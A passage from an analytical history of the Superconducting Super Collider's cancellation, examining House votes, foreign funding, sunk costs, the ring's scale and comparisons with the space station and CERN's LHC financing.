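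Resentment of the appropriators seems to have mattered a good deal. Boehlert told the House before the vote that it had to choose between standing firm and being "sabotaged by a small group of appropriations conferees". In 1992 the conference bill had drawn 64 more votes than the collider had won on its own in June. In October 1993 Myers's motion drew only 16 more than the collider did. The comparison is loose, because the first vote was on a whole bill and the second on a point of procedure, but it suggests that few members were still willing to defer to the committee. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993), the project's supporters may have thrown away their last chance of a compromise by shutting the critics out and then funding it in full.

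### New members, party and the deficit

The 1992 election brought in an unusually large class of new members, many of whom had campaigned on cutting spending. In what the institute called the key House vote on the collider, 81 of the 113 new members who voted opposed it. One Republican among them said most had arrived with a bias against it.

The new members did not decide the outcome, though. If the count refers to the October vote, 72 percent of them opposed the project, but so did 64 percent of everyone else. Without the new members, the collider would still have lost by 201 to 111. Turnover also explains only part of the change since 1989. Votes against the project rose by 189, from 93 to 282, and members first elected in 1992 could account for at most 81 of that increase. Most of the rest must have come from members who had been there in 1989 and changed their minds, since the 1990 election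 brought in relatively few new people.

Most of the House votes that the collider lost between June 1992 and October 1993 were Republican, although Milner argues that Clinton, a Democrat, withdrew support because the project was in a state that had gone over to the other party. In June 1992, 152 Democrats and 79 Republicans voted to end the project. The American Institute of Physics' *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists the members who still supported it in October 1993, which implies that 166 Democrats and 115 Republicans voted to end it that month. Republican opposition had grown by 36 votes and Democratic opposition by 14, leaving the project with the support of about a third of each party. A natural explanation is that some Republicans had backed the collider to support President Bush, who treated Texas as his home state and had visited the laboratory in July 1992.

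The collider was too small to make much difference to the deficit. Its $640 million for 1994 was about 0.2 percent of the $300 billion deficit that Slattery cited in the June debate, and canceling it saved nothing in the first year because Congress spent all of that money on the shutdown. Members more or less knew this, and Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas senator, had made the same point in 1992. But a first-term member described voting no as a way to send a message about cutting waste, and the laboratory's spokesman said, "We have become a symbol for cutting the budget deficit." The collider suited that role because its price was widely known and its jobs were concentrated in a few places, which made it safe to attack. The spokesman thought that the space station, which survived the same summer, was protected by having jobs in many more districts.

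In the October roll call, 143 House members voted for the collider. They included 27 of the 30 members from Texas and 6 of the 7 from Louisiana, where contractors planned to manufacture the magnets.

### The states that lost the competition

*Reversal of Fortune* (Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart, 1999) explains the loss of support mainly by the choice of a site rather than by the deficit. More than half of the states had competed for the collider. While the competition was open, their representatives had a reason to support the project because their own state might win. Once the department chose Texas, the other states would still pay their share of the taxes but get few of the jobs.

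An invented example shows how the same person could reasonably support the project and then oppose it. Seven states compete for a laboratory that will bring the winner $700 million in local benefits, and each state will pay $30 million in taxes towards it. If the states have equal chances, each has an expected benefit of $100 million for its $30 million, so all seven delegations vote yes. Once the site is chosen, the winning state gains $670 million after taxes and the other six each lose $30 million. The laboratory is the same, but six of its seven supporters now want to cancel it. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when people have good reason to adopt it at the start and good reason to abandon it later.

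Basuchoudhary and colleagues tested the idea on representatives' voting records from 1989 to 1993. They found that members from the former contender states were significantly more likely to switch from supporting the collider to opposing it.

The list of supporters from October 1993 gives a rough idea of how many House votes were at stake. The six finalists that lost to Texas were Arizona, Colorado, Illinois, Michigan, North Carolina and Tennessee. Together they had 69 seats in the House, and 8 of their members (12 percent) voted for the collider. In the rest of the country outside Texas, 108 of 336 members (32 percent) did. The difference is large, though the six states may have differed from the others in other ways. Illinois, for instance, was home to Fermilab, which competed with the collider for money.

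If members from the six states had supported the project at the same rate as other members, it would have gained about 14 votes and still lost by more than 100. The effect could be larger if it extended to the states that dropped out of the competition early, but this is hard to test because those states made up much of the country and are already part of the comparison group.

The timing also counts against the argument that losing the site was enough to turn a state's members against the collider. The department announced its choice two days after the election of November 1988, but seven months later, in June 1989, the House voted for construction by more than three to one. Some members from the losing states were already looking for faults. The Scientist's *Government Briefs* reported their interest in the $1.4 million that the department had spent mailing 17,000 copies of a 26-pound environmental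 study of the site decision. But most of them did not yet vote against the project. The loss of the site probably left their support weak, and the rising cost and the deficit then gave them a reason to oppose the collider. If so, the site competition helps to explain which members switched, but not so much when they did.

Reagan's officials had promised that the collider would be paid for with new money, and as long as physicists believed that, they could support it without risking their own funding. In 1991 the Department of Energy asked an advisory panel under Charles Townes what should happen if the high-energy physics budget had to shrink. The panel replied that the SSC should still be completed in 1999. It recommended against two smaller projects, a $204 million upgrade of the Tevatron and a new $184 million accelerator at Stanford. In the worst case it considered, Fermilab would lose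 9 percent of its operating budget and university research groups about 6 percent. Stanley Wojcicki, who chaired the department's main advisory panel on high-energy physics, wrote that the members felt they were being asked how to bring about the end of their own field.

The collider lost allies among scientists because it was indivisible. Physicists in other specialities, such as Philip Anderson of Princeton, had been complaining in public since the cost began to rise. Riordan thinks this split among physicists helped undermine the project's broad support in the House. David Goldston, who worked for Boehlert at the time, later said that Congress had listened to physicists who feared for their own funding.

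### The money from abroad

The plan needed $1.7 billion from other countries. By the end of September 1992, the department had about $15 million, less than 1 percent of that, in pledges and contributions of labour and materials from India, Russia and China. According to a summary on LegiStorm of GAO's report, the department was counting on another $1.1 billion by 1996. Most of it would have to come from Japan, where officials were still studying whether the project had merit.

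In September 1993 the Senate Appropriations Committee blamed Congress for part of the difficulty in securing foreign contributions. In its report, which the institute reprinted in *Senate DOE Appropriations Report Language* (1993), the committee said that the annual funding debate made foreign governments uncertain of the American commitment, so firm promises were hard to get. Opponents of the project then cited the missing money in the next debate, and that debate made the American commitment look even weaker.

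Some members of Congress wanted to make the project's dependence on foreign money explicit. In April 1992 GAO had suggested that Congress could make further funding conditional on firm foreign commitments by a certain date. That June, two supporters of the collider, George Brown and Robert Walker, proposed requiring the President to certify by 1 June 1993 that $650 million from abroad was in the Treasury. The House approved this shortly before it voted to end the project altogether. If the condition had become law, Japan would have had to decide whether to contribute knowing that Congress had promised to stop the project if it didn't. This might have forced a decision in Tokyo, but it might equally have confirmed to the Japanese that the Americans were not sure they wanted the collider.

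Herwig Schopper, who ran CERN from 1981 to 1988, blames the American negotiators for the failure of talks with Europe and Japan. Schopper (2015), in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN*, recalls a meeting in Washington at which representatives of Europe and Japan asked whether they could still discuss the collider's final design. The head of the American delegation replied that the President had decided to build it, and "you join or leave it". According to Schopper, this reply ended the negotiations. The partners were to help pay for a machine whose design they could not influence and which the Reagan administration was promoting as a way to restore American leadership in physics.

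Schopper led the laboratory that was planning the rival collider and was recalling events decades later, but other evidence supports his account. *SSC Debate*, in The Scientist, reported that both supporters and opponents in the 1989 House debate wanted foreign money but did not want to give up the technological benefits in return. Raddick's report on an American Physical Society panel quotes Goldston as saying that the department never seriously considered a site on the Canadian border, which he took as a sign that it was not really interested in partners. Schopper told the same panel that Europe had already committed to its own colliders at CERN, so a friendlier offer might have brought in little European money anyway.

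Schopper's explanation fits the order of events better for the early years. From 1989 to 1991 the collider won its House votes comfortably, yet no large foreign contribution arrived. The yearly debate can only have become a serious deterrent after June 1992, when the House first voted to stop the project. By then Japan had been considering a contribution for years. The Senate committee also had a reason to play down the problem, since it wanted the project to go ahead without foreign money if necessary.

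That position may have weakened the American case abroad, because a government that was certain the United States would finish the collider had less reason to help pay for it. More than 2,000 scientists from 23 countries were already working on the two detectors. A firm American commitment would have reassured a partner that wanted to join but feared cancellation, but it would also have given a partner that hoped to benefit without paying more reason to hold back. It is unclear from Japan's reasons for hesitating which kind of partner it was. Milner remembers Japanese colleagues worrying instead about how it would look at home for such a small group of physicists to ask for so much.

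The White House did not press Japan very hard either. Riordan found memos from March 1993 about a draft letter in which Clinton would have asked the Japanese prime minister for $1 billion. Advisers objected strongly because the letter might suggest that the collider mattered more to the United States than Japanese aid to Russia did. Clinton never sent it. Riordan thinks such a contribution might have saved the project. It would at least have removed one of the opponents' favourite arguments, but the deficit and the project's reputation for bad management would have remained.

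### Why past spending did not protect the project

In April 1992 GAO warned Congress that it expected funding to become more likely to continue as the investment grew and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not contribute. In *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), it urged Congress to insist on a working cost-control system and firm foreign commitments, because both were needed to protect what the country had already invested.

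The House voted to end the project ten weeks later. In fact, support there had been falling for as long as the investment had been growing:

| House vote | Federal money appropriated since 1988 ($ million) | Share of votes for the collider |
|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | 131 | 78% |
| 1991 | 590 | about 60% |
| June 1992 | 1,072 | 44% |
| October 1993 | 1,585 | 34% |

The expectation had some basis. People often continue a project because they have already spent a lot on it, even though that money is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. Past spending can also help a project for a sound reason, because each year of work normally reduces the cost of finishing it. Someone who ignores sunk costs should compare that remaining cost with the value of the finished project. A bridge that is 90 percent complete is usually worth completing even if starting it was a mistake.

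The cost of finishing the collider rose between 1989 and 1993. In early 1989 the official estimate was $5.9 billion and the government had spent about $0.2 billion, which left $5.7 billion to find. By October 1993 the government had spent about $2 billion with Texas's help, but the estimate had risen to about $11 billion, which left roughly $9 billion. Even without the costs omitted from the baseline, a member of Congress who considered only future costs and benefits saw a project that promised the same physics as before but needed more money to finish.

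The department's yearly request had also more than doubled since 1990, with the peak years of magnet production still to come. Each year, cancelling the project therefore offered a larger saving to anyone who wanted to cut the budget. With about a fifth of the work complete, opponents could say that they were giving up $2 billion to save $9 billion. That argument would have been much harder to make once nearly all the magnets were in the ring, and GAO might have been right about a project at that stage. The collider was most vulnerable to cancellation early in construction, when it was expensive enough to attract attention but far from finished.

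Technical progress did not make up for this. In August 1992 the laboratory ran five dipoles and a quadrupole together at full strength, the first test of the collider's basic repeating unit, and the magnets worked. By September 1993 contractors had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel. The Senate committee cited such achievements when it recommended the full $640 million. The project's share of the Senate vote fell only from 63 percent in 1991 to 58 percent in 1993. But few House members felt able to judge the physics. Newt Gingrich, then the second-ranking Republican in the House, said in 1992 that nobody there had the scientific background to know whether the collider was the best investment ever or the worst. Members could judge the price and the management, and the news about both had been getting worse.

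## What an unfinished collider was worth

When Congress ended the project, the laboratory in Texas had more than 2,000 employees, several new buildings and part of a tunnel, but no machine that could produce a collision.

### What existed in October 1993

Boring machines started on the main ring in January 1993. By October they had cut 16 of its 54 miles, according to the SSC Laboratory's *A Retrospective Summary* (1994). The Deseret News article *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993) reported 14 miles, and GAO counted about 15, including access shafts. Workers had also finished the tunnel for the initial linear accelerator, two magnet laboratories and a refrigeration plant. The builders had dug nearly a third of the ring but completed only about a fifth of the project, because they had not yet mass-produced the magnets.

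Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's director, wrote in the summary that nobody had found a technical obstacle to finishing. The same document describes two open problems. The last booster had to raise its magnets to full strength about 15 times faster than the main ring, and at that speed several of the dipoles stopped superconducting before reaching it. Physicists also had not settled whether the beam pipes needed a special liner to protect the vacuum. Neither problem looks fatal, but solving them could have added to the cost.

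### The cost of stopping

At first the department had no firm estimate of the cost of closing the project. In October 1993 officials suggested about $1.1 billion over five years, including a settlement with Texas. Excluding the settlement, the estimate was $695 million in February 1994 and $568 million by mid-March. The department had $735 million available, with $640 million from Congress and $95 million left over from 1993.

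GAO broke down the $568 million as follows:

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Settling subcontracts | 173 |
| Severance | 78 |
| Restoring the site | 25 |
| Everything else, including security, property disposal and a $41 million reserve | 292 |

In February the department had expected to spend $110 million on the site, because its contractor planned to refill the tunnel. Consultants advised that letting the tunnel fill with water would be better and cheaper.

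The department asked for another $180 million for 1995, partly to pay for new uses of the site. Officials admitted to GAO that the figure was a "placeholder". Congress appropriated nothing for that year, as the Department of Energy's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* shows.

Texas wanted a refund of $539 million. According to American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider*, the 1994 settlement gave the state $145 million in cash, $510 million in land, buildings and equipment, and a $65 million grant to turn the linear accelerator into part of a cancer treatment centre. The total was larger than the state's claim, but most of it was property from the cancelled project.

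### What was left to use

By March 1994 the Department of Energy had received about 80 suggestions for using the collider's assets. A Texas panel chose three to study further: a centre for superconductivity, a computing centre, and a facility for cancer treatment and isotope research. The superconductivity centre alone might have cost $20 million to $40 million a year to run, so even the salvage plans needed continuing funding. In its 1996 budget request, the department said it did not expect to ask Congress for such funding. It was offering its other programmes most of the equipment it had held back for the site.

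In 2006 the businessman Johnnie Bryan Hunt bought the site for $6.5 million to build a secure data centre, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Superconducting Super Collider Site, Texas*. Hunt died after a fall about six months later, and the plan was abandoned. Discover's *Selling Cheap Abandoned Half Finished Would Be Collider Facility* reports that the property was later for sale at the same price, with 135 acres, eight buildings, and tunnels that nobody had entered since the mid-1990s. Magnablend, a chemical manufacturer, bought it in 2012.

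The 135 acres sold for about 0.3 percent of the $2 billion spent on the collider. This understates the salvage value, because the equipment had already gone elsewhere and the sale covered only part of the original site. But digging was among the parts of the project that were furthest along, and a flooded tunnel has few uses.

The engineering knowledge lasted better. In *Modern and Future Colliders*, Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020) credit advances in accelerator technology, including magnet development for the SSC, with a substantial fall in the cost of colliders per unit of energy, and argue that this progress helped make the Large Hadron Collider possible. They give the credit jointly to the SSC and two other cancelled colliders, ISABELLE in New York and UNK in Russia, so it is hard to say how much the $2 billion spent in Texas bought. Accelerator physicists also returned to the SSC's design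 later. Sen's *SSC Parameter Review*, a set of slides on a CERN website, goes through the reasons for its injection energy, magnet aperture and spacing.

The American Physical Society's *October 1993*, a short history of the cancellation, reports that the rival fields of physics that had complained about the collider's cost got no increase in funding afterward. It reports that the biggest beneficiary was the Large Hadron Collider, where American particle physicists lobbied for a larger role.

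### Ten votes and one ring

Little of the collider could be salvaged, so nearly all of its value depended on finishing it, and therefore on winning every yearly vote. A project that needs ten such votes, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and ends at the first defeat has a 0.9^10, or 35 percent, chance of completion. If it is worth nothing unless finished, its expected value at the start is 35 percent of its full value.

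Now take a programme with the same total value and the same ten votes, but which insulates a tenth of a country's schools each year. If it loses the fifth vote, four-tenths of the schools are still warm. Its expected value is

(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^10) / 10 = 0.59

of the full amount. Projects that deliver their benefits in a few large stages fall in between:

| Equal stages, each useful on its own | Expected share of full value |
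|---|---|
| 1 (nothing until year 10) | 0.35 |
| 2 (every five years) | 0.47 |
| 5 (every two years) | 0.56 |
| 10 (every year) | 0.59 |

Half of the possible gain comes from the first split. One useful stopping point in the middle makes a project much safer, even if the project does not produce useful results every year.

If both projects spend the same amount each year, each can expect to spend 59 percent of its budget before it finishes or loses a vote. The school programme therefore breaks even if its full benefit equals its full cost, while the indivisible project needs a full benefit of about 1.7 times its full cost.

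This calculation again simplifies by treating the votes as independent. If the first vote settled all the others, both projects would have an expected value of 0.90. Real votes fall somewhere in between, so the gap between the two projects is probably smaller than the gap between 0.35 and 0.59. The odds can also change. The collider's share of the House vote fell from 78 percent to 34 percent in four years, so a fixed probability doesn't describe its chances well.

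### Why the ring was so large

A collider's ring of magnets is useless until it is complete, but physicists chose how large to make it. For magnets of a given strength, the ring's size grows roughly in proportion to the beam's energy. In 1986, Physics Today reported that the selected magnets would need a 52-mile ring to hold protons at 20 TeV. The 1983 advisory panel had recommended a total energy of 20 to 40 TeV, and the designers chose the top of that range.

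Physicists argued for 40 TeV because they did not know how particles acquire mass. The simplest theory predicted a new particle, the Higgs boson, but not its mass. They thought they might need collisions of up to 2 TeV between the particles inside the protons, and only about a tenth of the protons' energy would be available for such a collision.

In late 1989, as the cost estimate rose, the laboratory asked a committee of 13 physicists what it would lose by building a smaller machine. Hinchliffe (1989) reported the results in *The Superconducting Super Collider*. The table shows how far each search could reach in a year at the planned collision rate.

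| Search | Reach at 30 TeV | Reach at 40 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier of a new force (a heavier Z boson) | 6.5 TeV | 8.0 TeV |
| Heavy Higgs boson | 0.6 TeV | 0.8 TeV |
| Gluino, predicted by the theory of supersymmetry | 1.35 TeV | 1.60 TeV |
| Structure inside quarks | 18 TeV | 22 TeV |

For a light Higgs boson, the machine's energy made little difference. The committee wrote that the examples showed no "dramatic dependence on energy" between 30 and 40 TeV, and that a collider anywhere in that range would be an enormous advance. It still advised the laboratory to build the largest machine it could afford. Four of the members had posts at the laboratory, which may have made them less inclined to shrink the machine. In its 1994 summary, the laboratory wrote that the committee had strongly urged it to keep the full energy, which is firmer than what Hinchliffe had written.

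According to Riordan, Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, wanted to save money by cutting the collider's energy to 35 TeV. By Hinchliffe's figures, the collider would then have produced about 25 percent fewer of the heaviest particles. If the ring had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about 47 miles around.

In January 1990 a government advisory panel under Sidney Drell, the Stanford laboratory's deputy director, unanimously supported keeping the collider at 40 TeV, for reasons reported in Physics Today. The panel admitted that nobody could show that beams of 20 TeV would be enough and 19 TeV would not. But a lower-energy machine would need more collisions to find a heavy Higgs boson, and general-purpose detectors could not yet handle a higher collision rate than planned. The panel also considered a smaller ring for 17 TeV beams, with colder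 magnets that might later reach 20 TeV, but concluded that changes to the magnets and refrigeration would probably cancel out the savings. The Department of Energy's *Report of the 1990 HEPAP subpanel on SSC physics* called a smaller circumference "very unwise", because physicists would want a flexible and reliable machine for decades.

Riordan thinks that 40 TeV was "mainly a political choice". In 1984 European physicists had begun planning a 14 TeV collider for a tunnel that CERN was already building, and they thought 18 TeV was achievable. An American machine of 20 TeV would have looked too similar, and opponents were already asking why the United States did not join the European project instead. The Reagan administration wanted to restore American leadership, which required a machine that Europe could not match.

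The political and scientific reasons are compatible. Hinchliffe's figures show a real but gradual loss at lower energies, and there was no obvious point at which the machine became too weak. Competition with CERN could therefore easily decide the matter.

### Would a smaller machine have survived?

Panofsky's version would have been almost as indivisible as the original. It still needed a closed ring, 47 miles around instead of 54, and saving a few hundred million dollars would not have eliminated many of the annual funding votes.

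Riordan argues for a much larger cut. He thinks a 20 TeV collider, or perhaps a billion-dollar extension of existing facilities, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson long ago. One candidate was the Dedicated Collider that Fermilab proposed in 1983, which would have reached 4 to 5 TeV and was expected to cost about $600 million. Riordan concedes that the original design would probably have produced too few collisions to find the Higgs, but a 6 TeV version proposed in 1988 would likely have found it. The Large Hadron Collider found the particle in 2012 at 7 to 8 TeV, about half its design energy.

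Some of this is hindsight. The Higgs boson turned out to be light, at 0.125 TeV, a possibility physicists did not widely consider until the late 1980s. If it had weighed 0.7 TeV, the decision to build a larger machine would look much better. A small project could also be cancelled, as the 0.4 TeV ISABELLE was during construction in 1983, although largely because leading physicists preferred to put the money towards what became the SSC.

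The collider's scale also affected where it was built. In August 1988 James Cronin, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, urged physicists to put it at Fermilab, where the staff and much of the infrastructure already existed. Estimates of the saving on infrastructure ranged from $495 million to $3.28 billion. The department's estimates went no higher than $1.03 billion, but they did not include the value of an experienced staff. Riordan and his co-authors estimated the full extra cost of starting afresh in Texas at about $2 billion. But a project worth over $5 billion and 2,000 jobs was too valuable for the government to give to one state without a competition. Riordan thinks an upgrade costing less than $1 billion might have gone straight to Fermilab.

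Building the collider at an existing laboratory would also have made budget cuts or failure less wasteful. When Congress cut the budget, Fermilab's accelerator builders could have worked on something else for a year. The Texas laboratory had no other programme, so it had to pay idle staff. If the collider had failed, Fermilab could also have used any new building for its other work.

The SSC's last booster could have served as a halfway point. This ring, about 7 miles around with beams of 2 TeV, would have been the most powerful accelerator in the world when it started up. But it was designed to feed the main ring, with beams in only one direction at a time. A 2 TeV proton hitting a stationary target makes only about 0.06 TeV available for new particles, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The Tevatron's head-on collisions reached 1.8 TeV. If the designers had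 equipped the booster to collide two beams, it would have been roughly the size of the machine Fermilab proposed in 1983, and Congress could have stopped there and still had a working collider. That would have cost more at the start, and it might have tempted Congress to cancel the main ring.

### When it makes sense to stop

A decision that ignores sunk costs still has to count the cost of stopping. A project is worth continuing if

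value when finished > cost to finish − cost of stopping + salvage value

GAO reported that by February 1994 the Department of Energy had cancelled all but two of 1,278 subcontracts. One of the remaining two was for collider components valued at $3.1 million. Finishing them would cost another $544,000, while settling with the supplier would cost about $632,000. The department let the supplier finish, which was the right choice even if the components turned out to be worthless.

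In October 1993, finishing the whole collider would have cost roughly another $9 billion, while stopping cost about $0.6 billion plus the settlement with Texas. Leaving aside the settlement and the small salvage value, finishing made sense only if the completed machine was worth at least $8.4 billion on top of its running costs. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996) puts the planned running costs at $270 million a year for 25 years, or $6.75 billion in total at 1988 prices.

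Learning where mass comes from has no market price, so members of Congress had to judge its value themselves. A member who thought the physics was worth $7 billion more than the running costs should have voted to build in early 1989, when the official estimate for the project was $5.9 billion, and to stop in 1993, without having changed any opinion about physics. A colleague who put that value at $10 billion should have voted yes both times. Each vote would have been correct given the estimate at the time, but the finished collider would have cost $11 billion, which is $1 billion more than the colleague thought it was worth.

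Such comparisons depend on honest estimates. In 1990 the department's independent cost estimators calculated that the project would cost $11.8 billion, but the department relied on the laboratory's lower figures and told Congress it would cost $8.25 billion. If Congress had used the higher figure in early 1991, the member who valued the collider at $7 billion would have stopped the project after about $0.6 billion in federal appropriations instead of $1.6 billion.

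The option to stop can even make a project worth starting. A machine might be worth $9 billion when finished, but only after spending $2 billion would its builders learn whether finishing it costs another $4 billion or another $12 billion, with equal probability. If the government must finish either way, it will spend $10 billion on average and lose $1 billion. If it can stop on bad news, the initial work has a half chance of leading to a $5 billion gain and otherwise leads to nothing. That gain averages $2.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion more than the initial work costs.

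The survival calculation, with its fixed 90 percent chance, leaves out this benefit because it treats every cancellation as bad luck. The House was responding to real news about the SSC's cost, but in June 1992 it was also reacting to the failure of a balanced-budget amendment, which had no bearing on whether the collider was worth finishing.

Doubt about later votes further increases how much the collider must be worth to justify funding it for another year. Suppose that in 1993 it needed $1 billion a year for nine years, and that each vote after the current one had a 90 percent chance of success. A yes vote would then buy a 43 percent chance of a finished machine for an expected $6.1 billion. The collider would have to be worth more than $14 billion to justify that vote, compared with $9 billion if completion were certain. A member who valued it at $12 billion would have good reason to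 vote no just because other members might vote no later. That vote would in turn give the others more reason to expect the project to fail.

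## Was yearly funding the cause?

Congress ended the Super Collider by refusing one year's money, but it has funded other large projects one year at a time that were finished. Anyone who blames yearly funding has to explain why those projects survived. People who followed the collider closely have also blamed its size, its managers, the end of the Cold War and the value of the science.

### The rival explanations

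Riordan concluded in 2016 that the collider was too large and expensive for one nation to build mostly alone. He took the idea from Wolfgang Panofsky, who wondered in private after the cancellation whether it had been "a bridge too far". The United States had only a few thousand high-energy physicists, and in Riordan's view they lacked the influence to claim more than $5 billion of public money. They needed allies in Texas, the White House and the defence industry, and gradually lost control of the project to them.

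The United States could have afforded the collider, which even in its most expensive year would have cost less than a tenth of one percent of federal spending. The country had also paid for the Moon landings alone, through yearly appropriations. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (Giudice, 2011) puts the expected cost of that programme at $20 billion to $40 billion when Congress approved it almost unanimously. But the Moon landings were part of a race with the Soviet Union. Riordan's argument that the collider was "too large" works better as a claim about politics, meaning that too few people badly wanted a project of that size.

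It is also unclear whether partners were available. In AIP's interview *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*, the physicist who ran CERN from 1994 to 1998 repeats a story from Wataru Mori, a senior Japanese scientist. The prime minister had asked Mori to consult researchers in every field about giving the Americans $2 billion. Mori said he already knew the answer would be no, and the prime minister told him in that case to consult them very slowly. Riordan, the interviewer, thought $1 billion had been a realistic figure.

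GAO's auditors and Representative John Dingell put more weight on bad management. At a hearing in June 1993, Dingell ranked the collider "among the worst projects we have seen in terms of contract mismanagement", according to the American Institute of Physics. At the panel Raddick reported on, Thomas Kirk, the laboratory's deputy director during its closure, said that the manager who oversaw the magnet designers had no experience with magnets or cryogenics, and that the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another.

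Panofsky thought the oversight itself caused much of the damage. In a passage that Giudice quotes, he blamed "micromanagement" by the Department of Energy and constant outside inspection for leading the laboratory to discourage necessary technical changes in the name of cost control. The auditors may have kept coming back because the laboratory could not account for its costs, and their visits may have made it harder to run.

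Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, stressed the end of the Cold War and the pressure to reduce the deficit. Kevles, a historian of physics, sets out this argument at length in *Good-bye to the SSC*. He argues that particle physicists had prospered since 1945 because the government associated their work with national security. By 1993 that reason had gone. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the collider if the country still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union and the project would have improved national security. Savings on defence could not go to the collider either, because a 1990 budget law capped defence and domestic spending separately and barred Congress from moving savings between them.

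The timing fits, since the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and the House first voted against the collider six months later. But a recession and a growing deficit came at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which of them mattered most. Kevles notes that Congress approved several new initiatives in high-energy physics in the same year that it killed the collider, so it had not turned against the whole field.

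Other critics thought the collider was a poor use of money. In *Super Boondoggle*, a briefing paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Jeffreys (1992) argued that supporters had never shown it was worth more than competing research. Philip Anderson, a Nobel-winning physicist who studied solid materials, made a similar complaint. By his count, high-energy physics already received about ten times as much federal money per researcher as other fields.

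Members of Congress might have wanted to stop the collider for these reasons, and yearly funding gave them many chances to do it. Projects with similar weaknesses that faced similar votes help show how much those chances mattered.

### The space station

In June 1993 the House kept the space station by a single vote and voted two to one to end the collider. Both projects depended on yearly appropriations, and both had rising costs. Giudice notes that the station's expected cost was more than three times that of Europe's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and calls the scientific reasons for building the station rather weak. He works at CERN and is not neutral, but many American scientists said the same.

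Cancelling the collider mostly disappointed people in Texas, whereas the space station supported jobs in many more districts. Cancelling the station would also have broken agreements that the United States had already signed with Japan, Canada and several European countries.

The space station was also easier to divide than the collider. The partners launched it in pieces from 1998, and crews lived on board from 2000 while assembly continued. This cannot explain the 1993 vote, when no part of the station was in orbit, but it may have made the station safer from cancellation later.

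The station shows that a project can survive yearly votes despite rising costs and a disputed purpose, but it is poor evidence that such votes are harmless. If one member had changed sides, the House would have voted to end both projects in the same month, and only the Senate could have saved the station.

### How CERN pays for its machines

CERN also votes on its budget every year, even though its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is the usual example of what stable funding can do. The *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* requires the director general to submit detailed estimates for the following year by 1 September, and the Council, which represents the member states, must approve them. Under this treaty between European states, CERN built the LHC despite a large cost overrun and used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012.

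The CERN Council votes on each year's budget as part of a longer plan. CERN presented the LHC to its members as part of a programme for 1995 to 2005, with forecasts of staff and money. It still plans this way, and in 2025 it submitted its draft 2026 budget to the Council with a plan for 2026 to 2030. The Council decides each year even with the plan, but a delegate who wants to cut next year's money can see how the cut would affect later years.

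CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each member state's contribution on its national income and has the Council revise the scale every three years, so states do not bargain over their shares project by project. For 2026, CERN lists Germany's share at 20.4 percent, France's at 13.0 percent and Bulgaria's at 0.4 percent. Each state has one vote in the Council whatever it pays, and a budget needs the support of two-thirds of the states voting.

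CERN's member states also cannot easily vote against a single machine. CERN's *Draft Resolution Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project* placed the LHC in the laboratory's "basic programme", alongside its older accelerators. The Council had merged everything in the basic programme into a single programme in 1978, and under the convention a state cannot remain a member without taking part in that programme. A government that no longer wanted to pay for the LHC would apparently have had to leave CERN, and its withdrawal would have taken effect only at the end of the following year. In the House of Representatives, an opponent of the Super Collider could propose to remove it from a spending bill without touching the other projects in the bill, such as dams.

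Riordan adds that no parliament could summon the LHC's managers to testify under oath, as Dingell's subcommittee had summoned Roy Schwitters. Llewellyn Smith agreed in the AIP interview that the Council protected CERN's scientists from this, but he warned against idealizing the Council. He said its first delegates had championed CERN to their own governments, but since the late 1960s the governments had increasingly used the Council to control CERN. He added that the British and German delegates closely watched how CERN's cost affected the rest of their science budgets.

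Those two countries nearly stopped the LHC. In June 1994 they withheld approval until the members settled how much extra France and Switzerland, the host states, should pay, as a minister told the House of Lords in Hansard (1994). The Council approved the machine that December, on terms that CERN (1994) announced:

- Without money from outside the membership, CERN would build the LHC in two stages. It would reach 10 TeV in 2004, and more magnets would raise it to 14 TeV by 2008.
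- If other countries promised enough money by 1997, CERN could build the full machine at once.
- Contributions would not rise with inflation from 1995 to 1997. After that they would rise by 1 percent a year, while planners assumed inflation of 2 percent.
- The finance committee's recommendations on the budget would need the support of a majority of states that together paid at least 70 percent of it.

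These terms were stable but not generous. With steady inflation of 2 percent, the contributions would have bought about 12 percent less in 2004 than in 1994. The last rule also gave the large contributors a near veto. Germany, which paid 22.5 percent, could block a recommendation by joining with any state or group of states that paid more than 7.5 percent.

The two-stage plan gave the Council a useful segment to approve. Some physicists doubted that CERN could build the machine with a third of its magnets missing, but the plan let the members start without counting on foreign money. The Super Collider's managers had assumed $1.7 billion from abroad, and they had no smaller machine to fall back on when it did not come. CERN did find foreign partners, and in 1996 the Council approved the full LHC. At the same meeting, the Council cut CERN's income by about 9 percent because of Germany's budget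 problems.

### A tunnel that had already paid its way

CERN was also adding to machines it already had. The LHC went into a 27-kilometre tunnel CERN had dug for the Large Electron–Positron Collider, which ran from 1989 to 2000. The LHC's protons come from two older accelerators that physicists had already used for decades of other research. The Super Collider's builders had to dig a ring three times as long and build every accelerator that fed it.

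Some of this was deliberate. Llewellyn Smith told AIP that in about 1976 John Adams, one of CERN's leaders, wrote in a notebook that the LEP tunnel should be wide enough to hold a proton machine later. For the same reason, Llewellyn Smith argued against shortening the tunnel. LEP would have been worth building for its own results even if the LHC had never followed. By the time the Council voted on the LHC, much of the most disruptive work was finished and had produced physics results.

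*How much is too much*, a study of what countries can afford to spend on accelerators, recommends the same approach for a Chinese project, first building an electron collider to study the Higgs boson and later upgrading to a proton machine. Each stage is still a ring that does nothing until it is complete, but each decision puts less money at risk.

### The overrun of 2001

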